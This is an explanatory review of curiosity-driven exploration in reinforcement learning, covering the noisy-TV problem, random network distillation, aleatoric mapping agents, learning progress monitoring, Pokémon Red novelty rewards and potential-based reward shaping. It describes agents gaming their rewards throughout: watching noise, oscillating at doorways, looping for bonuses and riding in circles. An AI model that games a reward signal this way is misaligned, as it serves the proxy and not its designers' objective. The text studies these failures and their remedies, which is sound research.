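Burda and colleagues described their test in August 2018. They built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms in Unity, a game engine. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

When this maze had no television, agents trained only on the goal reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features they tested, random and inverse-dynamics. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when training ran long enough.

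A designer cannot fix the slowdown by removing the curiosity reward, because without that reward the agent never reached the goal, even in the maze with no television.

Inverse-dynamics features failed in the Unity maze, although Pathak's agent had used them to find its way through VizDoom with white noise over 40% of its view. The likely reason is that the VizDoom noise changed regardless of what the agent did, while in the maze one of the agent's actions changes the television channel. A new picture on the television is therefore evidence of which action the agent took, so a network that learns to guess the action will tend to keep the television in its features.

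*Beyond Noisy-TVs* calls these two cases state noise and action-triggered noise. With action-triggered noise, the agent has a remote control and can trigger the noise itself. Burda and colleagues write that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making real progress.

### The doorway

In their later RND paper, the researchers found the problem in an ordinary game. OpenAI says they had thought the noisy TV was mainly a theoretical concern for largely deterministic games like Montezuma's Revenge, where they expected curiosity to lead the agent to new rooms and objects. They tried several versions of curiosity based on predicting the next state, each combined with the score.

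These experiments used sticky actions: at each step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action. Without this randomness, an agent could learn a fixed sequence of button presses and replay it regardless of what was on the screen.

Burda and colleagues explain that when the agent is near the edge of a room, sticky actions make it impossible to know whether one more step will take it into the next room. The forward model can be wrong about this no matter how many times the agent has crossed.

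A simplified calculation shows why the doorway is so attractive when sticky actions affect the agent everywhere. Suppose the agent has been standing still and now chooses to step forward. It moves with probability 0.75 and stays put with probability 0.25. If the features of the two possible screens are a squared distance $D$ apart, the best prediction lies between them and has an average squared error of

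$$0.75 \times 0.25 \times D = 0.1875\,D.$$

In the middle of a room, the two screens differ only in the position of a small figure. At the doorway, one screen shows this room and the other shows the next, so they differ almost everywhere. With invented values of $D$ = 20 for the middle of the room and $D$ = 2,000 for the doorway, the average rewards are 3.75 and 375.

The entropy is about 0.8 bits in both places, so an agent rewarded for true surprise would have no immediate reason to prefer the doorway. Squared error makes the doorway more rewarding because the error grows with the size of the change on the screen.

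After crossing, the agent is right beside the same boundary and can turn back. Turning back takes no skill and carries little risk, whereas finding a new room can require a long series of dangerous jumps.

Burda and colleagues compared RND with a forward-dynamics version that differed only in its prediction task. This version received the previous screen and the action, and predicted the random network's output for the next screen. They expected it to behave much like RND, except where it could exploit randomness.

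| Game | RND bonus | Forward-dynamics bonus | Score only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent performed worse with the forward-dynamics bonus than with no bonus. Burda and colleagues saw similar oscillation in Pitfall! and Private Eye. It did not measurably lower the agent's score in Pitfall!, where none of the methods scored any points.

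Sticky actions do not always ruin a forward-dynamics bonus. In Venture, an agent with this bonus faced the same 25% chance of a repeated action but scored almost as well as RND, while an agent trained only on the score got no points. The damage seems to depend on whether the game has a place where a small uncertainty about the agent's position leads to a large change on the screen, and on whether the agent can easily reach anything better.

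Burda and colleagues identified the doorway as the cause by examining the trained agents' behaviour. They could have tested this more directly by training the same forward-dynamics agent without sticky actions. If it stopped oscillating and its score rose towards RND's, the randomness would account for the gap in scores.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues argue instead that an agent cannot trap itself with sticky actions, because the chance of a repeated action does not depend on what the agent does. The agent cannot change that chance, but it can in effect trigger the noise by standing in the doorway, where a repeated action changes the entire screen.

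### Is random network distillation immune?

OpenAI claimed in 2018 that RND is immune to the noisy-TV problem. It argued that the fixed target described earlier rules out prediction error caused by randomness or by a predictor too weak for the task. The predictor has the same architecture as the target, so some setting of its weights would copy the target exactly.

The argument holds for the doorway. A forward model cannot reliably predict which of the two rooms will come next. RND's predictor receives the screen after the step, when the agent is already in one of the rooms, and only has to match the target's output for that screen. Both rooms are familiar, so the agent receives almost no exploration bonus for crossing between them.

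Another experiment in the RND paper supports this. Burda and colleagues replaced the RND bonus with the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses the current screen and reconstructs it. As with RND, the right answer for each screen is fixed. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent did worse than RND but better than an agent with no bonus. Avoiding predictions about the future therefore helped even without the random target network.

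The argument is weaker when a random process keeps producing new screens, as static does. A television with 30 channels soon runs out of new pictures, but static on a screen of 84 by 84 black or white pixels has 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible patterns, so practically every frame is new.

OpenAI's argument shows that some setting of the predictor's weights would give zero error on static, but not that training will find it. The agent's reward for watching static falls only as fast as the predictor learns to copy the target on patterns it has not trained on, and that rate has to be measured experimentally.

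### A noisy room and an empty dimension

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested RND in an 11 by 11 maze with four rooms. The agent started in the top-left corner, and the goal was in the bottom-right. They added a number to the agent's observation that the agent could not influence. In the bottom-left room, this number was drawn at random between 0 and 11 at every step. In the other rooms, it was always 0.

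They compared PPO with an RND bonus against Single-Goal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning (SGCRL). An SGCRL agent receives a description of the goal state but no reward from the environment. It learns a representation in which states that tend to follow one another are close together, and it moves towards states that are close to the goal in this representation. When it visits a region without finding the goal, further training moves that region away from the goal in the representation, so the agent goes elsewhere.

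The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the SGCRL agent, even after it had found the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues also divided the maze into cells and counted how many each agent visited in 300,000 steps.

| Maze | Cells | RND | SGCRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No extra number | 121 | 82% | 90% |
| Random number in one room | 371 | 91% | 36% |
| Number the agent controls | 1,331 | 65% | 40% |

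The total of 371 cells is consistent with a noisy room of 25 cells, each split into 11 by the random number. RND visited about 338 of the 371 and SGCRL about 134. An agent standing still in the noisy room also visits new cells as the number changes, so these figures exaggerate how much the RND agent sought out the noise, and time spent in the room is a better measure.

The results are evidence against the RND agent being immune to noise, but the noise distracted the agent more than it trapped it. The agent's success rate fell by about 11% from 90%, while SGCRL's fell by about 8% from 98%. The comparison is uneven because SGCRL has information about what the goal looks like and RND does not. It would also be useful to measure how long the RND agent spends in the same room without the noise, as it may linger there anyway.

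The experiment in the last row of the table tested novelty without randomness. The extra number was the agent's position along a third direction, in which it could move freely. This direction was irrelevant to reaching the goal because the start and the goal were both at 0. RND still explored about 330 more cells than SGCRL. An agent rewarded for unfamiliar observations will explore any large supply of them, whether or not they are random.

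### A button that shows random pictures

Mavor-Parker and colleagues let agents trigger noise with an action, which turned out to be a harder test. They first tested this in Minigrid, a set of simple grid worlds with rooms and doors, where they added an action whose only effect was to replace about half of the agent's next observation with random values. RND explored well without this noise and poorly with it.

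They then added a button to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with random pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The agents trained on curiosity alone. Without the button, RND and curiosity based on inverse-dynamics features did better than methods that predicted raw pixels, but both were vulnerable to the noise when the button was added.

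The researchers also tested ensemble disagreement, which trains several forward models and rewards the agent when their predictions differ. The agent should eventually stop being rewarded for watching coin tosses, because after enough of them all the models predict the same average. The method worked despite the noise in Minigrid, but in Mario it did considerably worse when the button showed random pixels than when it showed photographs.

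Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that RND and ensembles fail when a trap contains many new states. The difference between pixels and photographs fits this explanation, since random pixels can form far more pictures than a fixed collection of photographs contains. RND therefore protects an agent much better from randomness between a few familiar outcomes than from noise that keeps looking new.

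### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose their own remedy, which they call aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs). "Aleatoric" refers to uncertainty that comes from randomness and that more data cannot reduce. The forward model makes two predictions for each pixel of the next screen, its average value $\hat\mu$ and its variance $\hat\sigma^2$. The reward is the squared error minus the variance that the model expected:

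$$r^i_t = \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat\mu_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \eta \sum_k \hat\sigma^2_{t+1,k},$$

where $k$ runs over the pixels and η sets how much of the expected variance to subtract. For the coin described earlier, the model learns to predict an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Each toss produces a squared error of 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is zero.

The model must not be able to cancel every error by predicting an enormous variance. For one pixel with error $e$, the training loss is

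$$\frac{e^2}{\hat\sigma^2} + \lambda \log \hat\sigma^2.$$

A larger variance reduces the first term but raises the second, and λ determines the price. If the pixel's true variance is $V$, the loss is lowest at $\hat\sigma^2 = V/\lambda$. The agent's average reward for watching pure noise is then

$$V\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{\lambda}\right).$$

The agent's reward for noise is zero when η and λ are equal and negative when η is larger. When λ is larger, the agent still gets a positive reward for watching the television.

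The noise buttons barely affected AMA agents in Minigrid. In Mario and Space Invaders, AMA did far better than ordinary pixel prediction when the button was available and about as well when it was not. Every method except AMA failed badly in the Mario test with random pixels. AMA's progress in that test declined slightly late in training, which the researchers attribute to the boredom that other curious agents show in Mario.

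Mavor-Parker and colleagues also varied the two settings in Mario. The third column below gives the average reward from noise, calculated with the formula, and the last two give the greatest distance the agent travelled.

| η | λ | Share of noise still rewarded | Distance, no button | Distance, noise button |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 598 | 641 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 616 | 715 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
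| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1,092 | 451 |

Adding the button reduces the distance only in the two rows where noise still earns a positive reward. The drop from 568 to 516 is too small to mean much, since the distance rose by 100 in other rows. The drop from 1,092 to 451 is more convincing.

The last row also suggests that the protection may reduce exploration when there is no noise, since the agent that subtracted the smallest share of the variance travelled farthest. A model may predict a high variance for a part of the level it has not yet learned, and subtracting that variance removes some of the reward for going there. However, these are single figures with no measure of spread, and the main experiments found little difference between AMA and ordinary pixel prediction when there was no button.

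The settings mattered much more in Minigrid. With η = 1 and λ = 0.1, the agent visited 100 new states without noise and 92 with it. When λ was 1, the figures were 85 and 5. The formula should give no reward for noise at λ = 1, so the model must have underestimated the variance. Mavor-Parker and colleagues say that Minigrid's sparse observations make the network less likely to predict uncertainty. A designer who doesn't know in advance what the noise looks like could easily choose the wrong value.

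They also acknowledge the more basic weakness that the predicted variance may not match the true randomness. The prediction is least reliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent is supposed to go.

### A natural trap in Bank Heist

Researchers had added the television in all these experiments. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a natural equivalent in the Atari game Bank Heist while watching published videos of an agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity. The player drives a car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Each time the car leaves a maze through the side of the screen, the banks reappear in new places.

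The curious agent explored the maze at first, then began driving in and out of it over and over while dropping dynamite. It could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Most of the other methods the researchers tried avoided this routine but did not explore especially well either.

Adding the AMA correction to the inverse-dynamics agent got it out of the trap. A version of AMA that predicted pixels also explored well in four of its five runs, but stopped exploring in the fifth. In that run, it learned that the police would not chase it if it robbed no banks, and some of its games lasted longer than the 10-million-step training period.

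This agent solved the noise problem and explored the maze, but it did so by avoiding the banks, which are the point of the game. A reward that ignores noise can therefore improve an agent's exploration without helping it achieve the game's objective.

### Rewarding improvement

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method proposed in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returns to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding errors that shrink. It uses a forward model and a second network, the error model. Both are updated at regular intervals. Let $\varepsilon^{(\tau)}$ be the logarithm of the forward model's mean squared error after update number $\tau$. The error model $g$ learns to predict, from the current screen and action, how large the error was before the latest update. The reward is the difference:

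$$r^i_t = g^{(\tau)}(x_t, a_t) - \varepsilon^{(\tau)}_t.$$

Suppose the latest update cut the error in a new room from 8 to 4. With natural logarithms, the agent earns log 8 − log 4, or about 0.69. The coin's error stays at 0.25, so the agent earns nothing for it. A single frame of static may be slightly easier or harder to predict than usual, but these differences average out to about zero.

The logarithm also makes the reward depend on the ratio between the errors, so halving a small error gives the same reward as halving a large one. A doorway that changes the whole screen would have no advantage over a change of a few pixels.

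*Beyond Noisy-TVs* compares the forward model's error with the expected error, rather than with the error of a saved copy of the old model on the same screen. It argues that the saved copy may happen to predict that screen well, which can make the reward negative even when the model has learned something from the new data. Under the paper's assumptions, using the expected error avoids this, and the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

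One of those assumptions is that random noise has the same strength everywhere. A noisy television in only one room violates this assumption. The paper says the theory is hard to extend to other kinds of noise and relies on experiments for those cases.

One experiment used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for the two were similar from the start and fell to zero after about 150 steps. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two until then, so an agent using AMA could be distracted early in training.

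The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. LPM had the best coverage in both noisy versions, visiting 1,434 places when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when the idle action triggered a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards screens far from those already seen in the episode did slightly better than LPM, visiting about 1,276.

In several Atari games, LPM scored nearly as well after the researchers added idle buttons that showed random photographs. Its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and barely changed in Ms. Pac-Man. The competing method that had scored highest in Space Invaders without the photographs lost its entire score when they were added.

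LPM's main weakness appeared in MountainCar, a simple control task in which a car builds up speed to climb a hill. The researchers removed the usual rewards, placed three new ones at random and measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent explored. In the noisy version, the agent could trigger random observations, during which the car stayed frozen.

| Reward | Explored, no noise | Explored, with noise |
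|---|---:|---:|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Without noise, LPM did much worse than ensemble disagreement and inverse-dynamics curiosity, and two other methods the paper tested also beat it. One possible reason is that the model's error in a new place is high both before and after its latest update, so the agent may get little reward there until the model starts to improve. With noise, LPM came first, but its results varied so much between runs that its lead over ensemble disagreement is uncertain.

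AMA's poor result is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Mavor-Parker and colleagues. The tasks differ, and because AMA is sensitive to its settings, a rival group may not have found the best ones. Still, the result suggests that a designer can't count on AMA to work in a new environment without further tuning.

LPM partly addresses the earlier objection that learning progress takes too much computation to measure at scale, since LPM needs only two networks. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that it uses about as much computation as AMA and much less than an ensemble.

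## Pokémon Red: new screens and moving scenery

An agent can get stuck watching scenery even when its reward isn't based on prediction error. In the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), software engineer Peter Whidden described training an agent on the Game Boy game Pokémon Red with a reward for unfamiliar screens. In one early attempt, the agent stood in the first town beside some animated water. Later agents were instead rewarded for reaching new positions on the map. Whidden and the researchers who followed him also rewarded other things, such as stronger Pokémon, so most of the evidence is about novelty combined with other rewards.

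### Goals thousands of steps apart

In Pokémon Red, the player walks across a grid of connected maps, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them to fight battles. Some towns along the way have a gym with a leader to beat. The game has no running score to guide an agent between these goals.

*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-wrote, describes how far apart the game's goals are. At each step, 24 frames apart, the agent presses one of seven buttons, and even a short dialogue takes at least 10 steps. In 30 playthroughs, skilled people needed an average of 5,403 steps to beat Brock, the first gym leader, and 11,188 to reach Cerulean City, where the second gym is. The end of Cerulean City is about a fifth of the way through the game.

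The agent's discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 3,000 steps away counts for about 0.01% of its full value. Pleines and colleagues therefore reward intermediate progress. When they removed only the reward for exploring, the agent visited an average of 35 map positions and reached none of the seven milestones they tracked.

### Comparing each screen with stored ones

Whidden's first exploration reward depended on what the screen looked like. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agent earned a point whenever noticeably different pixels appeared. Whidden's code repository, *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red*, calls the method "frame KNN", after k-nearest neighbours, a standard way of finding the stored items most similar to a new one. In outline, such a reward works like this:

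1. The agent presses a button, and the game shows a screen $x$.
2. The program searches its store $M$ for the most similar screen.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold θ, the agent earns the reward and the program adds $x$ to the store.
4. If the difference is smaller, the agent earns nothing.

As a formula, with $d$ measuring the difference between two screens,

$$r^i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \min_{y \in M} d(x, y) > \theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

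In Pallet Town, where the game begins, this reward favoured standing still. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours*, a company blog post that draws on Whidden's interview with TechCrunch, attributes this to the animated water and grass and to pacing characters. It quotes Whidden's conclusion in the video that "admiring the scenery" was more rewarding than exploring the rest of the world, by the project's objective.

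A few moving elements can produce many different screens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the water has 8 phases and two characters can each stand in 20 places. A player standing still could then see 8 × 20 × 20 = 3,200 different screens. If the water changes 200 pixels and each character changes 100, all of these screens count as new under a threshold of 50 pixels.

Raising the threshold to 500 would stop the reward for standing still, because all the movement together changes only 400 pixels. Walking into an unfamiliar street changes far more and would still count. But too high a threshold would miss real discoveries, such as a cave passage that looks much like the previous one.

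GamesRadar reports that the agent went on through Viridian Forest to Pewter City, where Brock's gym is. It does not say how Whidden stopped the staring, so a higher threshold is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the progress.

### Unfamiliar is different from unpredictable

The agent in Pallet Town resembles one caught by the noisy-TV problem, but its reward doesn't depend on prediction. It would stop earning reward from coin tosses once it had seen both faces, whereas an agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching them forever.

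A large clockwork display has the opposite effect. Like the step counter in ARC-AGI-3, it becomes predictable to a forward model but keeps showing arrangements the agent has not yet seen. Only something like static, which is both unpredictable and always new, defeats both rewards.

Pallet Town is closer to deterministic than random. Pleines and colleagues explain that much of Pokémon Red looks random, but the game's random numbers depend on the player's input, so the same button presses produce the same game. The characters might still be hard for a forward model to predict from the screen alone. The reward for new screens doesn't depend on that difficulty, since it would be just as high if every character walked a fixed route.

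This affects which remedies can work. Mavor-Parker's agents subtract the noise that their model predicts, which addresses unpredictability, but Whidden's reward needed a different definition of what counts as new.

### From screens to coordinates

In October 2024, Whidden released a second version of his training code that replaced the screen comparison with a reward based on map coordinates. Pleines and colleagues use the same idea. Their agent earns 0.005 for each coordinate it has not yet visited in the current game.

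This is a simple form of counting, in which the first visit earns the full bonus and later visits earn nothing. The record resets with each new game, so the route out of Pallet Town earns the same bonus in every game throughout training. The researchers also give the policy a 48 by 48 picture that marks visited coordinates around the player.

With a reward based on coordinates, moving water no longer matters because it doesn't change the player's position. The amount of the screen that changes doesn't matter either. The reward also distinguishes places that look alike, which a screen comparison may treat as the same place. This may help in Mt. Moon, the cave between the first two gyms. The agent in Whidden's video got deep into the cave but never found its way out, which GamesRadar blames on the similar-looking passages.

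According to Whidden's repository, the second version reaches Cerulean City, on the far side of the cave. Coordinates may not fully explain this progress, since the new version included other changes. HyScaler reports that Whidden had already got an agent through the cave soon after the video, by changing some of the rewards and trying a different learning algorithm.

Pleines and colleagues call their coordinate reward naive, but it depends on knowledge that the screen comparison did not need. It solves the problem of irrelevant scenery because the designer decided in advance that position was what mattered and extracted it from the emulator's memory.

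### How much novelty the mixture can take

Whidden's agent was rewarded for seeing new screens, and at first it ran away from every battle because fighting delayed its exploration. According to GamesRadar, he then added a reward based on the total level of the agent's Pokémon, which led it to fight and to catch more of them.

Pleines and colleagues give 2 points for each completed event, such as a trainer battle or a step in a quest, along with rewards for raising levels and restoring health. One event is worth the same as 400 new coordinates. They tested how the balance affects play by changing one reward at a time. The table shows some of the results, and its last three columns give the share of games that reached each point.

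| Player | Coordinates visited | Milestones (of 7) | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean | Finished Bill's quest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skilled people | 1,997 | 7.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard agent | 4,275 | 4.19 | 99% | 85% | 11% |
| Agent with memory | 2,534 | 3.93 | 76% | 49% | 48% |
| No healing reward | 5,637 | 3.94 | 99% | 91% | 0% |
| Exploration reward × 10 | 3,284 | 1.04 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
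| No exploration reward | 35 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each setting had only five training runs, the figures come from the best point in training, and many varied widely between runs. The difference between the standard agent and the last two rows is large enough to hold despite these limitations.

With ten times the usual exploration reward, the agent explored almost exclusively. It avoided battles and menus, which use up steps without reaching new coordinates. A calculation shows how the larger weight can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose a trainer battle takes 100 steps and the agent could otherwise reach a new coordinate at every step. With the standard weight, an endless supply of new coordinates is worth

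$$\frac{0.005}{1 - 0.997} \approx 1.7.$$

Fighting first delays all of that by 100 steps, which reduces its value by about 0.43. The points for winning, discounted over the same 100 steps, are worth about 1.5, so the agent should fight. If the weight is ten times larger, the reduction is about 4.3 and the victory is still worth only 1.5, so the agent should walk away.

The agent with the larger exploration reward visited fewer coordinates than the standard agent. Each game starts with a budget of 10,240 steps, and every completed event adds 2,048 more. The standard agent completed about 35 more events on average, which gave it roughly 72,000 extra steps to explore. The other agent had little incentive to earn those steps, because they come at the end of the budget and its discount factor of 0.997 gives it an effective horizon of only about 333 steps.

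How much harm the larger weight does depends on the length of the game. An earlier version of *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the agent also reached Cerulean City with this weight when every game lasted a fixed 81,920 steps, though it still avoided battles and menus. The agent probably got this far because a longer game gave it time to visit all the new coordinates near the start, leaving only those beyond Brock.

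### Progress that coordinates cannot register

People completed every milestone while visiting fewer than half as many coordinates as the standard agent. Most of a map's coordinates aren't on the route to a milestone, so an agent can collect a lot of exploration reward by walking all over fields that a person would cross once. The agent without the healing reward explored more widely than any other in the table but completed slightly fewer milestones than the standard agent.

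Progress can also require the player to return to places already visited. Early in the game, the player has to collect a parcel in the second town and take it back to Pallet Town. The way back contains almost nothing new, whether the reward compares screens or coordinates. HyScaler reports that Whidden's agent struggled with this, so he started each game after the delivery. Pleines and colleagues usually did the same.

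In one experiment that kept the errand, though, the agents still went on to beat Brock in 79% of games. Those agents also earned points for completing events, which can make a return trip worthwhile even if it offers little novelty.

Some progress requires hardly any movement. In a house near Cerulean City, the player has to help a character named Bill by completing three interactions in a fixed order, and leaving early resets the sequence. The coordinate reward gives nothing for these interactions, and once the agent has crossed the room, the nearest unvisited coordinates are outside. Among agents playing with faster text and no battle animations, 71% visited the house but only 19% finished the quest.

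Novelty is probably only one reason for that failure. The agents with memory, which used a recurrent network, reached Cerulean City in only 49% of games but finished the quest in 48%. Pleines and colleagues suggest that memory helped these agents keep track of what they had done.

Novelty also does little to encourage beating the second gym leader, Misty. The standard agent beat Brock in 99% of games but Misty in only 27%. Beating Brock opens the way to Mt. Moon, and so to new coordinates, but the player can reach the next city without beating Misty. Misty is also a harder opponent, which may explain part of the difference.

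A small tree blocking the third gym, in Vermilion City, stopped all the agents. The player can remove it only with a move called Cut. The agent would have to find the item that teaches Cut, catch a Pokémon able to learn it, teach the move through the menus and use it in front of the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires these actions. Reaching the coordinates behind the tree would earn a reward, but an agent that never gets past the tree cannot learn from that reward, just as Mario could not learn to jump the pit from scenery on the far side.

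A screen-based reward would register a few of these steps, since an unfamiliar menu or dialogue looks new, but it would also reward opening menus for no purpose. That remains a problem even with more elaborate rewards. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) say that agents often get stuck in action loops, press menu buttons pointlessly or wander. They add explicit mechanisms against loops and repeated presses, and set their agents the modest goals of leaving the house, reaching the tall grass and winning the first battle against a rival.

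Pleines and colleagues propose, but did not test, replacing the coordinate reward with prediction-based curiosity or random network distillation, which they think might be less sensitive to the choice of weight. Both methods would calculate novelty from the screen, so the moving water and pacing characters could again earn a reward, at least until the networks had learned them.

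## Adding curiosity to the score: how the bonus changes play

Most agents that use curiosity train on a mixed reward, the score plus β times the intrinsic reward. The value of β affects what the agent does, as with the Pokémon Red agent whose exploration reward was too large. Designers rarely know the right value in advance.

The policies that maximize the score plus a curiosity bonus can differ from those that maximize the score alone. Some researchers adjust the bonus's weight during training to keep the agent focused on the score. Others rewrite the bonus so that it provably cannot change which policies are best. In Montezuma's Revenge, though, the first methods with this guarantee did worse than a plain RND bonus.

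### A loop worth more than the goal

As an illustration, take a discount factor of 0.99 and an agent about ten steps from a goal that is worth 1 and ends the game. Seen from where the agent stands, the goal is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9. Nearby is a loop where the weighted bonus comes to 0.02 a step. If that bonus never fades, going round the loop forever is worth

$$\frac{0.02}{1 - 0.99} = 2.$$

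The best policy for the mixed reward is to stay in the loop, which scores no points in the game. More training makes this worse, because a better-trained agent finds the loop more reliably.

A smaller β would solve this. The agent prefers the goal once the loop's bonus falls below about 0.009 per step, but this threshold depends on the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.999, the goal is worth 0.99 and the loop is worth 20, so the bonus has to fall below about 0.001 per step. An agent that looks further ahead is easier to distract here because it counts more of the endless bonus.

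Now suppose the bonus fades. Waiting one more step lowers the goal's value to the agent by 1%, or about 0.009, so the agent should stay in the loop only while the next step's bonus is larger than that. If the bonus on the $n$th step is $0.02/\sqrt{n}$, the agent should leave after four steps. The fading bonus therefore only delays the agent's arrival at the goal. Once the bonus has reached zero everywhere, the policies that were best for the score alone are best again.

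This works only if the bonus runs out. If visit counts reset with each new game, the agent earns the same bonus for delaying every time, and noise can keep prediction error high forever. But if the bonus disappears before the agent has found the goal, the agent has only zero rewards to learn from.

Chen, Hong and colleagues built a small game with this kind of distraction for *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022). The agent sees a five-by-five patch of the map around it and earns 1 point for every step it spends at a goal near the top. At the start of each game, red dots appear in new places along a corridor at the bottom, so an RND agent keeps earning a bonus there. Over five runs, agents with the RND bonus scored lower than agents trained on the score alone.

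### Rewards that cancel out

Reward shaping, which adds rewards to make a task easier to learn, is older than training deep networks on curiosity and led to similar accidents. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

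Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some of these well-known bugs to the form of the added reward. They proposed giving each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adding

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose square A has a potential of 0 and square B a potential of 1, with γ = 0.99. Moving from A to B pays 0.99, and moving back pays −1. The second payment comes a step later, so it counts for −0.99, and the round trip is worth exactly zero. The agent earns something for approaching B and loses the same amount for going away.

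The same cancellation works along any path. The discounted total is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel in what is called a telescoping sum. If play goes on forever and the potentials stay within fixed limits, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's actions don't affect where it starts, so this term changes every policy's value by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

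When a game ends after $N$ steps, a last term, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, is left over, and the agent can affect it by influencing where it finishes. The usual fix, which Forbes and colleagues credit to Marek Grzes, is to set the potential to zero at the end of the game.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original reward, apart from simple rescaling, may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about the environment.

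An ordinary novelty bonus is not potential-based. Visit-count bonuses and squared prediction errors are never negative, so the agent gains reward for entering an unfamiliar room and loses none for leaving it. A round trip through two unfamiliar rooms therefore always yields a positive total bonus. Novelty also depends on everything the agent has seen so far, whereas Ng's potential depends only on the current state.

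Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) state the difficulty exactly in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. Let $U_t$ be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step $t$ onwards. The bonus at step $t$ is then $U_t - \gamma U_{t+1}$, which has Ng's form with $-U_t$ as the potential. But $U_t$ depends on what the agent does next, so the term left over after cancelling differs between actions and can change which action is best.

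### Paying the bonus back

Their remedy, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), lets the agent collect its bonuses as usual, then subtracts them all on the last step of the game, increased to offset discounting. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 earned 100 steps before the end leads to a deduction of about 0.055. Discounted back to the step when the agent earned the bonus, that deduction is exactly 0.02, so the net gain is zero.

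A curiosity bonus can help even if it is subtracted again at the end of the game. The agent needs a lot of training to link that subtraction to something that happened near the beginning, and in the meantime the bonus still draws it to new places.

The delay can also mislead the agent. If every game ends with a large penalty, the agent may learn that the places it reaches late in the game are bad, even when it should explore them. Forbes and colleagues therefore offer a normalised version that first subtracts the average bonus, so the final penalty is close to zero on average.

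Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues introduced in the paper cited above, lets the designer choose when the agent repays. In the version they tested, repayment comes after a fixed delay of $D$ steps:

$$F'_t = F_t - \gamma^{-D} F_{t-D},$$

with any remaining debt due on the last step. A delay as long as the game gives PBIM. With no delay, the bonus and the repayment cancel at once, and the agent might as well have no bonus. The proof requires that the agent repay each bonus exactly once and never before earning it. The bonus also must not depend on the agent's future actions, a condition that RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) meet.

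They tried both methods on DoorKey, an eight-by-eight Minigrid map where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. Each game stops after 640 steps. The bonus was $\alpha/n$, where α corresponds to β and $n$ is the number of visits to a square within the current game, counted separately for when the agent has the key and when it doesn't.

Such a bonus can make it worthwhile to procrastinate. If the goal is within immediate reach and the agent has been on its present square $n$ times, waiting there for one more step pays when

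$$1 - \gamma < \frac{\alpha}{n+1}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, each wait lowers the return by 0.01 and adds a bonus of at most 0.0025, so the agent should go straight on. With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, each wait lowers the return by 0.005, and the first adds a bonus of 0.0125. The table compares these two settings. "Route" is the average number of steps in a game at the end of training, and "training" is how long the agent took to reach that level.

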